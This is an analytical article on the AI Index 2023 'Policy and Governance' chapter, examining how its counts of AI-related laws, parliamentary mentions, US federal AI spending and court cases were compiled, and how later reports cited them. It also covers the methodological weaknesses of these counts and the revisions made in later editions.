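# The AI Index 2023 policy chapter and its count of AI laws in 127 countries

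## What the chapter reported and how its figures were cited

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence that gathers data on research, the performance of AI systems, investment, education, public opinion and government policy. It is an independent project at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and a steering committee from universities and industry directs it. The idea came from the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term Stanford programme, and the first edition appeared in 2017. The report is intended for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public.

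The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) was the sixth edition. Later writers cited the counts of AI laws in its Chapter 6, "Policy and Governance", as a sign of how fast governments were acting on AI. According to Stanford HAI's announcement of 3 April 2023, *2023 AI Index* (2023), the tracking of legislation grew from 25 countries in the previous edition to 127. The team applied the wider list to every year from 2016 onwards, so the added countries do not by themselves explain the rise it found. However, they make the 2023 edition's totals not comparable with those of the previous edition.

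The chapter's headline results were these:

- National legislatures in 127 countries passed 1 law containing the words "artificial intelligence" in 2016 and 37 in 2022. Over the seven years 31 countries passed 123 such laws.
- The phrase came up 1,340 times in the parliamentary records of 81 countries in 2022, nearly 6.5 times the figure for 2016.
- The US government's AI-related contract spending reached $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2022, about 2.5 times the 2017 level.
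- US federal and state courts had 110 AI-related cases in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016.

The chapter also lists 62 national AI strategies released since 2017 and counts 284 policy papers on AI from US-based organisations in 2022. In the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 11 AI-related laws passed in 2025. This figure covers only the G20 countries and uses a different method, so it does not continue the series that ended at 37.

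### Bills, laws, regulations and proxies

A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It becomes law once the legislature has passed it and any other required assent has been given, but most bills never get that far. According to the 2023 edition, members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022, and 9 became law. The AI Index's global figure covers only enacted laws, but its charts call them "bills passed into law", which has led some readers to write "bills" when they mean laws.

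An agency regulation is a binding rule that a ministry or regulator issues under its existing powers. In March 2025, for instance, Chinese regulators required labels on AI-generated content. Companies must obey such rules as they would a law, but a count of laws passed by legislatures doesn't include them.

People usually use "AI regulation" in a wider sense, to mean binding rules on an activity, whoever makes them. A law about AI need not regulate anything in that sense. For example, one of the nine US laws of 2022, the AI Training Act, requires the government's budget office to provide AI training for officials who manage federal purchasing, but it places no duty on companies that build or sell AI systems.

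Many readers of the chapter wanted to know how fast governments were adopting binding rules on AI. That is hard to measure, because somebody would have to read each law and judge what it requires people to do. It is much easier to count the laws that contain a particular phrase. This count is a harmless proxy as long as it moves with the adoption of binding rules, but few of those who cited the figures asked whether it did.

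### From interest to regulation

The AI Index team itself claimed fairly little. It put the law count under the heading "Policymaker interest in AI is on the rise" and introduced the parliamentary mentions as "another barometer of legislative interest". As a measure of interest, the figures are hard to fault, because a legislator who writes AI into a budget act has paid some attention to AI, whatever the act does.

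The wording was looser elsewhere in the same edition. According to its overview, the chapter shows which countries are "leading the way in setting AI policies", a claim about achievement. Jack Clark and Ray Perrault, the co-directors, wrote in their introduction that policymakers were talking about AI "more than ever before", although the team's count of mentions fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022.

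Stanford HAI's announcement contains a plainer mistake. After giving the rise from 1 to 37, it says the laws dealt with topics such as the dangers of automation by AI and the use of AI to forecast the weather. In the chapter, both examples come from debates, not laws. The British MP Angela Eagle had asked about over-automation during a committee sitting on a financial services bill, and a Zambian minister had told the National Assembly about a forecasting system that the government was developing with the University of Zambia. The institute was therefore already confusing its count of laws with its count from debates on the day of the announcement.

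Early summaries from outside Stanford varied considerably in how careful they were. Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of AI Index*, a notice from an online observatory of digital policy, kept close to the original. It reported the figures of 31 countries and 123 laws, described the nine American laws as "laws containing mentions of AI", and drew no conclusion about regulation.

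The British law firm Burges Salmon, whose clients want to know what rules they face, issued a briefing called *Global AI Index 2023* while the EU's AI Act was still going through the legislative process. In it, Whittaker listed the counts among the findings "relevant to AI regulation" but warned that "not all references to artificial intelligence are equal". Some of the laws were not about AI, and while some might have a significant impact, others would not. His examples included a Spanish equality law that asks public bodies to consider bias in their algorithms where technically feasible, and a Philippine act that sets up a commission on education. He concluded only that the growing number of references reflected AI's growing role in society, and told readers to look at the particular laws to judge the effect on a particular organisation.

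The Bertelsmann Foundation's *Which Countries are Regulating AI?* dates from about the first days of June 2023, judging by its mention of an upcoming European Parliament vote due by 14 June. The foundation answered the question in its title largely with the chapter's numbers, without such caution. It singled out Maryland, California, Massachusetts and Washington as states "making significant progress on AI regulation" because each had passed between five and seven AI-related laws. The 2023 edition describes one 2022 law from Maryland and one from California, and neither looks like progress on regulation. Maryland's law told a state department to study whether digital tools, including AI, could help restore Chesapeake Bay. California's was the annual budget, which included $1.3 million to improve a university childcare centre and develop an AI "mixed-reality classroom" there.

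The foundation also wrote that southern Europe was "taking the lead" within the EU, with Portugal, Spain and Italy responsible for 22 of 57 laws. The chapter's chart gives those three countries 13, 10 and 9 laws, or 32 in total, and 22 is the figure for the United States. The error does not weaken the foundation's ranking, since the true share is larger. A more basic problem is that the ranking judges who is regulating by the number of laws containing a phrase.

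International bodies began citing the figures a year later, by which time the 2024 edition had raised the total to 148 laws in 32 countries. Gutiérrez (2024), in a consultation paper for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, offered that total as evidence that legislatures had "increasingly shown interest in regulating AI". The AI Index had written of interest in AI, not of interest in regulating it. The UNESCO paper also defines regulation narrowly, as a binding set of rules, and excludes laws that "merely mention AI incidentally or marginally", but the 148 laws include many of that kind. Gutiérrez did add that the laws refer to AI "in different degrees", but this qualification was not widely repeated.

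It was gone by the time the paper reached the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened gathering of governments, companies and civil society groups. Slides about the paper on the forum's website list the 148 laws under the title "AI regulation – initiatives underway". Notes from a forum working-group meeting, written in late summer 2024 while UNESCO was still taking comments, go further. They record "significant progress in regulating AI" and cite as evidence that 32 countries had passed laws mentioning AI.

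UNESCO's final text, *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), is more careful. It gives no total in its executive summary and says only that "many countries" have passed laws explicitly mentioning AI. *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation*, a report by the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, describes the laws as "explicitly addressing AI" rather than mentioning it, and says their number has grown steadily since 2016.

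Most people who see the figures today probably see them in a chart. Our World in Data, a widely used source of statistics on global problems, republishes the AI Index's counts as a running total. *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) stated that a law was included if the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in its title or text. Its only warning about accuracy was that a very large act with several AI provisions counts once, so the total may be too low. It gave no such warning about laws that mention AI only in passing, which inflate the total if it is read as a measure of regulation. A cumulative line also can never fall, so a year with little legislation still looks like growth.

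The chart's successor, Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), uses the new G20 data. It also gives better advice, cautioning that the number of laws "does not capture their importance", since one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. HAI likewise writes in the 2026 edition that volume is "not a measure of significance".

The *Nature* editorial *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026) cited the 2025 edition's figures of at least 30 laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. It said that if current trends were a reliable guide, many countries would be enacting more "AI-related laws and regulations". Two yearly totals are weak evidence of a trend, and the law count has never included regulations issued by agencies. The 2026 edition cannot show whether the editorial was right, because its count of 11 laws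 for 2025 covers far fewer countries.

Burges Salmon's *AI policy* suggests a sounder way to use that edition's numbers. It cites 25 laws in the United States and 17 in South Korea since 2016 as a sign of growing "legislative activity", a phrase the count can support. For evidence of something more substantial, it names the dedicated national AI laws of Japan, Italy and South Korea, which readers can look up and judge.

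### More laws as a better score

The AI Index team also uses the counts in its own ranking of countries. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) describe an interactive website that scores 36 countries on 42 indicators. They define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country, and they sort the indicators into eight "pillars", such as research, the economy and infrastructure. The policy and governance pillar has three indicators: whether the country has a national AI strategy, how many AI-related laws it has passed, and how often its legislature has mentioned AI. Fattorini and colleagues call their indicators proxies for the underlying concept.

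The tool first converts each count to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's count − lowest count) ÷ (highest count − lowest count)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars for the final index. In the 2023 edition's law counts for 2022, the United States passed nine laws, Spain five, Germany one and many countries none. The first step would turn these counts into scores of 100 for the United States, 56 for Spain and 11 for Germany. If Congress had passed eighteen laws that year, Germany's score would have been half as high, even though nothing in Germany had changed. Where a country's figure is missing, the tool fills in the median of the other countries, so a country whose parliamentary records the team cannot search gets a middling score.

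Every additional law therefore raises a country's score, whatever the law does. A ban on some use of AI counts as much as a subsidy, and a paragraph in a budget counts as much as a comprehensive statute. This is defensible as a measure of activity. But Fattorini and colleagues also want the tool's policy sub-index to identify leaders in creating an "enabling policy environment for AI", and treating more laws as better for that purpose is an assumption, since some laws restrict AI. A government that decides its existing laws already cover AI well enough also gets no credit for that on the law indicator. The Bertelsmann Foundation had treated the same kind of count as a measure of how far governments were reining AI in. Both readings are compatible with the count because it doesn't record what the laws require.

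Fattorini and colleagues rank Britain first in policy and governance for 2023. Yet the British government's plan at the time, as Gutiérrez describes it, was for regulators to take a set of principles into account when applying existing rules. The 2023 edition lists only 6 AI-related laws in Britain between 2016 and 2022, compared with 22 in the United States, but more parliamentary mentions of AI than in any other country. Britain's high rank probably reflects debate more than legislation.

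*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes indices of this type more broadly, including Stanford's. It argues that they record how much governance there is, but that there is no standard measure of whether a law makes AI systems safer or reduces the harm they do.

Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that their choices affect the result. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median of the four as its default. Users can change any weight with a slider and can also compare countries per capita. Anyone who thinks the law count matters too much can set its weight to zero. However, the sliders run from 0 to 10, so a user who believes that a country is better off with fewer AI laws cannot give the count a negative weight.

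## Counting laws by searching for a phrase

The figure of 37 laws for 2022 is a keyword count, a tally of documents that contain a chosen phrase. In the chapter's appendix, the Stanford AI Index team explains the method in one paragraph and then lists 127 places, with the web address of the database it searched for each. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The team searched each legislature's website for "artificial intelligence", translated into the local language, in the full text of laws.
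2. Where a database could search only titles, the team used the website's general search function.
3. It kept laws that a national legislature had passed, and a president or monarch had signed, between 2016 and 2022.
4. It dropped any law that the country had since repealed.
5. It counted each remaining law once, however many AI provisions the law had.

The method takes little work and is in principle easy to repeat, because nobody has to decide what a law is about. But an outsider would struggle to repeat it because the appendix doesn't list the translated search terms or name the countries whose databases could search only titles.

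Both omissions matter. In Polish, for example, "artificial intelligence" is *sztuczna inteligencja* as the subject of a sentence but *sztucznej inteligencji* after "of", so a search for one exact form can miss the other. The chapter describes five national laws from 2022 as examples, and only the American one has "artificial intelligence" in its title. In any country where the team searched only titles, it would have missed laws like the other four.

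The databases also differ in what they contain. Portugal's is the official gazette, which publishes every new act as a separate document, while Germany's is a collection of current federal law, in which each amendment is merged into the statute it amends. This difference may explain part of Portugal's lead over Germany, 13 laws to 3. The team used a Saudi embassy's website for Saudi Arabia, and the address listed for Belize appears to lead only to acts from 2022.

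The address for Poland looks like a mistake. The team listed *Monitor Polski*, which carries parliamentary resolutions, presidential orders and official announcements. Statutes appear in Poland's other official journal, *Dziennik Ustaw* (the Journal of Laws). If the team searched only *Monitor Polski*, it could not have found any Polish AI laws.

### The results by country

The search found 123 laws in 31 of the 127 countries and none in the other 96. The chapter charts 14 countries for the whole period and 16 for 2022. The bars for 2022 add up to 37, the year's total, so every country missing from that chart had no laws counted for 2022.

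| Country | Laws in 2022 | Laws in 2016–22 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 22 |
| Portugal | 2 | 13 |
| Spain | 5 | 10 |
| Italy | 2 | 9 |
| Russia | 2 | 9 |
| Belgium | 2 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6 |
| Philippines | 4 | 5 |
| Austria | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 0 | 5 |
| France | 0 | 4 |
| Germany | 1 | 3 |
| China | 0 | 3 |
| Japan | 0 | 3 |
| 17 other countries | 7 | 19 |

Five countries passed just over half of the 123 laws, and the United States alone passed about a quarter of those from 2022. Outside the top three, no country passed more than two that year, so one extra budget act or education law could have moved a country several places up the 2022 ranking.

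### What the example laws do

The chapter describes ten laws from 2022, five national and five from US states. The team picked them to show a range of subjects, so we cannot infer from them what share of all the laws regulates AI. They do show that a law can be counted even if it says little about AI.

Spain's equal-treatment law devotes an article to AI and automated decisions. According to the chapter, it establishes that algorithms used in public decision-making take account of bias, transparency and accountability where technically feasible. The text in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2022), is weaker. It requires public bodies to encourage ("favorecerán") mechanisms for that purpose and to promote impact assessments. It also requires both public bodies and companies to promote ethical and trustworthy AI. A court would find it hard to decide that anyone had broken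 such a rule.

Other parts of the same law are much firmer. A business may not discriminate when it offers goods or services to the public, and anyone who does must compensate the victim. A bank whose software rejected customers on a forbidden ground would presumably break this rule, although the rule never mentions AI. So the Spanish law regulates some uses of AI, but mainly through articles that a search for the phrase would not have found.

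The Kyrgyz law on a Creative Industries Park is meant to promote business. The law firm GRATA International explains in *On the adoption of the Law of the Kyrgyz Republic* that the law creates a special regime for the park and defines a creative industry broadly, as economic activity based on creativity and intellectual property. According to the chapter, the park is intended to speed up the development of creative industries, including AI. An AI company might benefit from the law, but neither description includes any limit on what such a company may build or sell.

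The Philippine law has even less to do with AI. The *Second Congressional Commission on Education (EDCOM II) Act* (2022) set up a commission of five senators and five representatives to review the country's education system for three years and recommend reforms. The phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs once, in a list of new technologies that also includes blockchain data sharing and quantum computing. Without it, the commission's work would have been the same, but the count of Philippine AI laws for 2022 would have been three instead of four.

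Strictly, the act doesn't even meet the team's condition that a president or monarch must have signed the law. It became law on 23 July 2022 without the president's signature, as the Philippine constitution allows. The team was right to count it, since it is as much a law as any other, but the written condition is evidently narrower than the one the team applied.

The American example, the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, is at least about AI throughout. Congress gave the budget office a year to start the training and told it to update the course at least every two years. The course must cover how AI works, what it can do for the government, and risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The act leaves out the Defense Department and expires after ten years. It places no duty on companies that sell AI systems, but it could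 eventually affect them if officials who take the course buy more carefully.

California's budget belongs to the separate count of state laws and isn't one of the 37. The California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2022* (2022), as amended that June, lists the university's childcare centre and its AI classroom as two unrelated projects, separated by a semicolon, but the chapter's description makes it sound as if the classroom was for the children at the centre. Sacramento State's *$1.4 million state budget earmark includes funding to improve Children's Center playground* puts the childcare money at $1 million, much of it for a safer playground surface. The other $300,000 of the $1.3 million was for a classroom for three-dimensional data analytics. That grant was apparently enough for the whole budget to count as an AI-related law, although the same section also funds unrelated projects such as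 a sea otter tank at the Monterey Bay Aquarium.

Two of the chapter's other examples are closer to what most people mean by regulation. Latvia amended its national security law to restrict certain companies important to national security, including one that develops AI. Alabama prohibited police from making an arrest based solely on a facial recognition match. Each counts as one law, the same as the Philippine and Californian examples.

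### Places and rules outside the search

The chapter calls all 127 places countries, but eleven are territories: Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Curaçao, the Faroe Islands, Gibraltar, Greenland, Guam, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Macao and the Northern Mariana Islands. The other 116 are states, including Kosovo, compared with the United Nations' 193 members. Guam is an odd inclusion because it is a US territory with fewer than 200,000 people, and the team left the 50 US states out of its global count. None of the eleven territories had an AI-related law in 2022, so they did not affect that year's total. The 2025 edition covers 116 areas, which according to Our World in Data still include Hong Kong and Macao.

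More seriously, the list omits Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, the fourth, fifth and sixth most populous countries, as well as Egypt, Thailand and Peru. The team says it tried to cover every country but could not always find a public database of laws. Its map correctly shows such countries as having no data, but readers who see only the total cannot tell that they are missing.

The count also includes only acts of national legislatures, which leaves out regulations and standards. The team wrote that it hoped to cover these in future editions. For example, the count omits the rules on recommendation algorithms that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies. Since March 2022, these rules have required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbidden the use of algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Providers whose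 services can sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state. The rules are binding and cover some of the most widely used AI systems in the world, but government agencies made them, so China's count for 2022 is zero, compared with one for the Kyrgyz Republic.

The count leaves out European Union law for a similar reason, since the EU's legislature isn't national. In October 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their systems use to recommend content. The act applies directly in all 27 member states but doesn't add to the count for any of them. The same method would also exclude the EU's AI Act of 2024, probably the best-known AI law in the world.

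### Which way the errors run

The total of 123 is very probably too low as a count of national laws that contain the phrase. Missing countries, searches that reach only titles, inflected languages and searching the wrong Polish journal would all cause the team to miss laws, and it is hard to think of a mistake that would add many. Dropping repealed laws also lowers the total. It affects the early years more, because legislatures have had more time to repeal older laws, which makes the rise look slightly steeper. Few laws are repealed within seven years, so this effect is probably small.

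As a measure of binding rules on AI, the count is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes laws that only mention AI in passing and laws that provide subsidies or training programmes. A yearly budget that keeps funding the same AI project would also inflate it, since each budget is a new law. The count leaves out agency rules, EU law, and laws that govern AI under another name, such as "algorithm" or "automated decision". It also counts each omnibus law, a large act that bundles many separate measures, only once. The team gives the example of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, an American law that contains several AI measures but counts as one.

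The ranking of countries deserves little weight, because there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, especially within each country. The count will be too high for a country whose legislature often lists new technologies in its statutes, and too low for one that governs through its ministries.

The rise over time is more reliable. The team used one list of places for every year, and an increase from 1 to 37 is too large to be explained by a few missed laws, so more laws did use the phrase. Some of the increase may reflect a change in vocabulary, though. Drafters who want to sound up to date will mention AI more often when it is in the news, and the count will then rise even if legislatures regulate no more than before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) partly addressed this problem by sorting the laws by their relevance to AI.

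### Bills that take two years

For the United States, the chapter also compares the number of laws with the number of proposals. Members of Congress proposed 134 AI-related bills in 2021, and 3 (2%) became law that year. In 2022 they proposed 88, and 9 (10%) became law. The team reported this increase under the heading "From talk to enactment".

The number of laws tripled, but the percentages are misleading. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill introduced in the first year can still pass in the second. Most of the 134 bills from 2021 were still pending when that year ended.

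The AI Training Act was introduced in one year and became law in the next. According to ProPublica's *S.2551*, a page in the news organisation's bill tracker, it was introduced in the Senate on 29 July 2021. The Senate passed it on 17 December 2021, the House of Representatives passed it in late September 2022, and the president signed it on 17 October. It therefore lowers the chapter's success rate for 2021 and raises the rate for 2022.

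The appendix doesn't explain how the team counted federal bills, so it is unclear whether the 88 bills counted for 2022 include bills left over from 2021. They can't include all of them, because 131 of the 2021 bills had not become law by the end of 2021.

It makes more sense to treat the two years as one Congress, in which 12 of 222 AI bills became law, or about 5%. One would need the same percentage for 2019–20 to tell whether Congress had become more willing to pass AI bills. The 2019–20 Congress passed 6 AI laws, but the chapter doesn't include the number of bills proposed.

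Part of the jump also comes from the fall in new bills. If members had proposed 134 again in 2022, the rate with nine laws would have been just under 7%. A fall in the second year of a Congress is unsurprising, since members have good reason to introduce a bill while there is plenty of time to pass it. In 2023, the first year of the next Congress, Stanford HAI counted 181 new bills.

Congress's two-year cycle does not fully explain the nine AI-related laws of 2022, since 2018 and 2020 were also second years and each produced only three. The increase was real, though small in absolute terms. The success rate also understates how many bills become law, because Congress often copies the text of a small bill into a large one, such as the annual defence authorisation act. The small bill then looks like a failure even though its contents are law.

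State legislatures appear to pass AI bills much more readily than Congress. They proposed 60 in 2022 and passed 21, or 35%. California passed five of them and Maryland three. From 2016 to 2022 the states passed 57 AI-related laws. Maryland passed the most, seven, while 26 states passed none. The AI Index explains its method better for the states. It counts a state law only if the phrase is in the final version, and its count of proposals includes bills that passed, bills still pending and bills that had died. But some state legislatures, such as California's, work in two-year sessions, so their figures have the same timing problem as those for Congress.

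The chapter contrasts the 35% in 2022 with 2015, when, it reports, the states passed 1 of 5 proposed bills, "representing 16%". One in five is 20% and one in six is nearly 17%, so there may have been six bills, or someone may have miscalculated. The comparison is weak either way, because one more law in 2015 would have doubled the rate and brought it close to the 2022 level.

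## Counting parliamentary mentions, federal spending and court cases

Legislators discuss AI far more often than they pass laws about it. Governments pay for a good deal of AI research and software, and courts apply existing laws to AI products. The 2023 chapter has figures on all three. Later editions changed these figures, as they did the law count, and dropped some of them.

### Mentions in parliaments

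The Stanford AI Index team counted legislative mentions much as it counted laws, by searching the records of parliamentary proceedings in 81 places for the phrase "artificial intelligence". It found 1,340 mentions for 2022, 13% fewer than in 2021, but the chapter's highlights report only the rise since 2016. AI came up at least once in 46 of the 81 places in 2022, and Spain (273), Canada (211), the United Kingdom (146) and the United States (138) accounted for 57% of the mentions.

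The count of parliamentary mentions gives a passing reference to AI the same weight as a substantial argument about it. In one of the chapter's examples, the Brazilian deputy Gustavo Fruet named AI alongside 5G and the Internet of Things while presenting a bill on remote work for parents of young children. The Japanese legislator Kohei Otsuka, by contrast, argued that Japan should update its constitutional guarantees of human rights, partly because companies or governments could use AI to score individuals and discriminate against them.

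The records also differ from place to place. China's National People's Congress doesn't publish full proceedings, so the team searched only the premier's annual report on the government's work. For Belgium, the appendix lists the website of the Brussels regional parliament, not the national one. The addresses it lists for three other countries lead to speeches by the head of parliament (Andorra), parliamentary questions (Malta), and an archive of laws and decrees (San Marino). A low figure for any of these places is weak evidence that its legislators rarely discuss AI.

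Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) compared mentions with laws and found that countries whose legislators talk more about AI generally pass more laws about it. It named Belgium, Portugal and Russia as exceptions. But the team was still using the Brussels parliament's website for Belgian debates, while it took Belgian laws from a national database. Belgium might have fit the pattern if the team had searched the national parliament's debates.

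The count also does not adjust for how much a parliament sits. The 2023 edition gives Spain 832 mentions for 2016–22, and the 2024 edition gives it 886 for 2016–23. If both totals are right, Spain had 54 mentions in 2023, down from 273 the year before. Spain held a general election in July 2023, and its parliament did little ordinary business for months. This is a more likely cause of the drop than a loss of interest in AI, because ChatGPT was making headlines at the time.

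### How the unit changed

In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI lowered the 2022 figure from 1,340 to 1,247 mentions, without giving a reason where it reports the number. It counted 2,175 mentions for 2023, a 74% rise that the edition describes as nearly doubling.

The 2025 edition changed the method to count each parliamentary session that mentions AI once, no matter how many speakers mention it or how often. The total for 2023 fell 28%, from 2,175 to 1,557. The team also dropped six places from its list, but only Israel is likely to have contributed many mentions. Stanford HAI called the resulting differences from earlier totals "minor".

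The changes between editions were sometimes very large for individual countries. The new rule more than halved Britain's total, from 1,490 mentions for 2016–23 in the 2024 edition to 710 for 2016–24 in the 2025 edition, even though the second figure covers an extra year. It did not change Spain's total for 2016–23. Spain had 1,200 mentions for 2016–24 in the 2025 edition. Removing the 314 from 2024 leaves 886, the same number as in the 2024 edition.

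The team may always have counted sessions for Spain but previously counted individual mentions for Britain, where the official record is easy to search speech by speech. Or it may have recounted Britain and not Spain. Either way, at least one of the two editions ranked the countries using different units. Britain led the 2024 edition's ranking and Spain leads the 2025 edition's, by equally wide margins, but neither ranking is good evidence of which parliament pays more attention to AI.

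The upward trend is more reliable. Under the new rule, mentions rose by a further 21% to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 level. A change of unit can't easily produce such large growth if the team applies the same unit to every year.

### Committee reports and hearing witnesses

For the United States, the team also counted mentions of AI in committee reports, in which congressional committees explain bills or present the results of investigations. It searched Congress.gov for "artificial intelligence" and found 73 mentions for the Congress of 2021–22. Of these, 20 came from the House Appropriations Committee, which handles government spending. The committee's reports cover much of the federal government every year, so AI has many chances to appear in them. The 2025 edition has 136 mentions for the Congress of 2023–24.

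Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures legislative attention by the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress, and has no count of mentions in the world's parliaments. There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The witness count covers one country and a different activity, so it is not a valid extension of the older series.

Unlike a keyword count, the new figures show who was speaking. Companies supplied 13% of the witnesses in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the one that began in 2025. Over the same period, the share from government fell from 35% to 10%, and the share of academics fell from 26% to 15%. The 2026 edition calls industry the largest group, although the mixed category "other", which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is slightly larger at 38%. The number of witnesses is still a rough measure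 of attention, since one hearing with eight witnesses counts for more than two hearings with three each.

### Three measures of federal spending

The 2023 chapter has three figures for US federal money spent on AI, and they are easy to confuse.

The chapter puts the US federal budget for AI research and development outside defence at $1.7 billion for fiscal year 2022, which ran from October 2021 to September 2022. The figure excludes classified research and comes from NITRD, a government programme that coordinates research on networking and information technology.

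The label "nondefense" appears to be wrong. Stanford HAI broke the same series down by agency in the 2024 edition, and the list included the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA. The agencies' budgets for fiscal 2023 add up to the published total of $1.79 billion only with the $642 million for those two included. For fiscal 2022, the civilian agencies on the list had a total of about $1.2 billion, not $1.7 billion. The 2024 edition dropped "nondefense" from the heading and the chart but kept it in the appendix.

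The chapter also reports a slight fall in this budget, from $1.75 billion in fiscal 2021 to $1.73 billion in 2022. An earlier government report had put the 2021 figure at $1.53 billion. The 2024 AI Index went back to that lower figure, which makes the change a 13% rise.

The second figure is the Defense Department's request for unclassified research, development and testing specific to AI. The department asked Congress for $1.1 billion for fiscal 2023, 26% more than it had received for 2022, and $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024. Actual spending may differ from these requests because Congress can approve more or less than a department asks for.

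The third and largest figure comes from Govini, a defence technology company that uses its own software to sort federal awards into categories. Govini put government spending on AI at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2017 and $3.28 billion in 2022. The chapter's claim that "contract spending" had grown about 2.5 times is based on these totals, but only $2.05 billion of the 2022 total was for contracts. Another $1.15 billion went to grants and $0.09 billion to "other transaction" agreements, which let agencies fund work such as prototypes outside the normal purchasing rules.

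The three figures add up to about $6.1 billion, but the sum is meaningless because the same money can be counted more than once. A National Science Foundation grant to a university for machine-learning research is part of the foundation's research budget and can appear again among Govini's grants. A DARPA project could appear in the NITRD total, in the Defense Department's request and, once DARPA has hired a company to do the work, in Govini's contracts. The figures also describe different stages of spending, since a department first requests money, then receives a budget and then makes awards. The request in the chapter is also for a later year than the other two figures.

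### Govini's figures and the AI Index's own

Govini's method is hard to check from outside. According to the 2024 edition, Govini's staff start with search terms, remove those that bring in irrelevant awards, and use machine learning to classify large volumes of contract data. Company experts then review the categories. The edition doesn't list the search terms.

The federal spending categories changed considerably between editions. In the 2023 edition, the largest category for 2022 was "decision science", at $1.19 billion. The 2024 edition's chart omits it and raises the 2022 figures for machine learning from $0.41 billion to $0.88 billion and for autonomy from $0.69 billion to $1.24 billion. The 2022 total fell by only 3%, to $3.19 billion, so most of the decision science money had evidently been moved to other categories. Comparing the editions by category would therefore show large changes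 in spending that did not happen.

For the 2025 edition, the AI Index stopped using Govini and made its own estimates. The team used language-processing software to find AI-related awards in public records of contracts and grants. In the 2026 edition it revised the method and added other transaction agreements. That edition gives running totals, from which one can work out each year's spending by subtraction:

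| Year | Govini, 2023 edition | Govini, 2024 edition | AI Index, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.29 billion | – | $0.27 billion |
| 2018 | $1.56 billion | $1.38 billion | $0.49 billion |
| 2019 | $1.83 billion | $1.90 billion | $0.81 billion |
| 2020 | $2.41 billion | $2.47 billion | $1.24 billion |
| 2021 | $2.70 billion | $2.59 billion | $2.44 billion |
| 2022 | $3.28 billion | $3.19 billion | $4.00 billion |
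| 2023 | – | $3.33 billion | $4.87 billion |
| 2024 | – | – | $5.85 billion |

Between 2017 and 2022, spending grew about 2.5 times by Govini's figures and about 15 times by the AI Index's. Most of the difference comes from the early years, for which Govini's figures are several times higher.

One reason is probably how the AI Index dates spending. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI explains that it counts only money committed after AI-related activity first appears in an award. If a ten-year research project began working on AI in its sixth year, its grant money from the first five years would not count. Stanford HAI chose this rule to avoid overstating past investment, and it makes the early years look smaller.

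The two sources also seem to cover different kinds of work. For 2022, Govini found $2.05 billion in contracts and $1.15 billion in grants, while the AI Index's later figures imply about $0.6 billion in contracts and $3.4 billion in grants. The totals for that year are fairly close, but largely by coincidence.

Govini's categories suit a company that sells to the defence sector. In the 2023 edition, autonomy and decision science together made up 57% of Govini's total for 2022, and these two categories may include drones and planning software that others would not call AI. The AI Index's own estimates depend much more on scientific grants. The 2025 edition's examples include projects to improve the reading of X-ray images of blood vessels and to build drones that monitor soil. By its count, the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds most federal medical research, awarded 44% of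 the AI grant money from 2013 to 2023.

The AI Index's own spending estimates also change between editions. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported $5.2 billion in contracts and $19.7 billion in grants for 2013–23, about $25 billion altogether. The 2026 edition's total for the same years is $14.6 billion, over 40% less, even though it includes a type of award that the earlier estimate left out. Adding 2024 brings the total to $20.4 billion, which is still less than the 2025 edition's total through 2023.

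All these sources show that federal spending on AI rose considerably after 2017, but they differ on how much it rose and what the government was paying for. Any citation of the "2.5 times" figure should therefore always name Govini and the edition.

### Court cases

The chapter's last count covers court cases. The Stanford AI Index team and Elif Kiesow Cortez, a scholar of AI law, searched US federal and state cases from 2000 to 2022 for phrases including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making". The search found 110 cases for 2022. The chapter doesn't name the database the team used or explain whether a case counts once a year or once for every ruling.

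The team acknowledged in a footnote that some of the cases "did not directly concern" AI law, and it planned to identify the more relevant ones later. Judges often describe a company's business before the dispute itself, so the count could include a case about an unpaid invoice because the seller makes machine-learning software. The number of such cases will grow as more companies sell AI products, even if courts settle no new questions about AI.

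The chapter's breakdown by type of law isn't very useful. The largest group is "civil" law, with 32 cases, followed by intellectual property with 21 and contract law with 15. But in the United States, contract disputes and most intellectual property disputes are also civil cases, so the "civil" group seems to contain the cases that fitted no other category.

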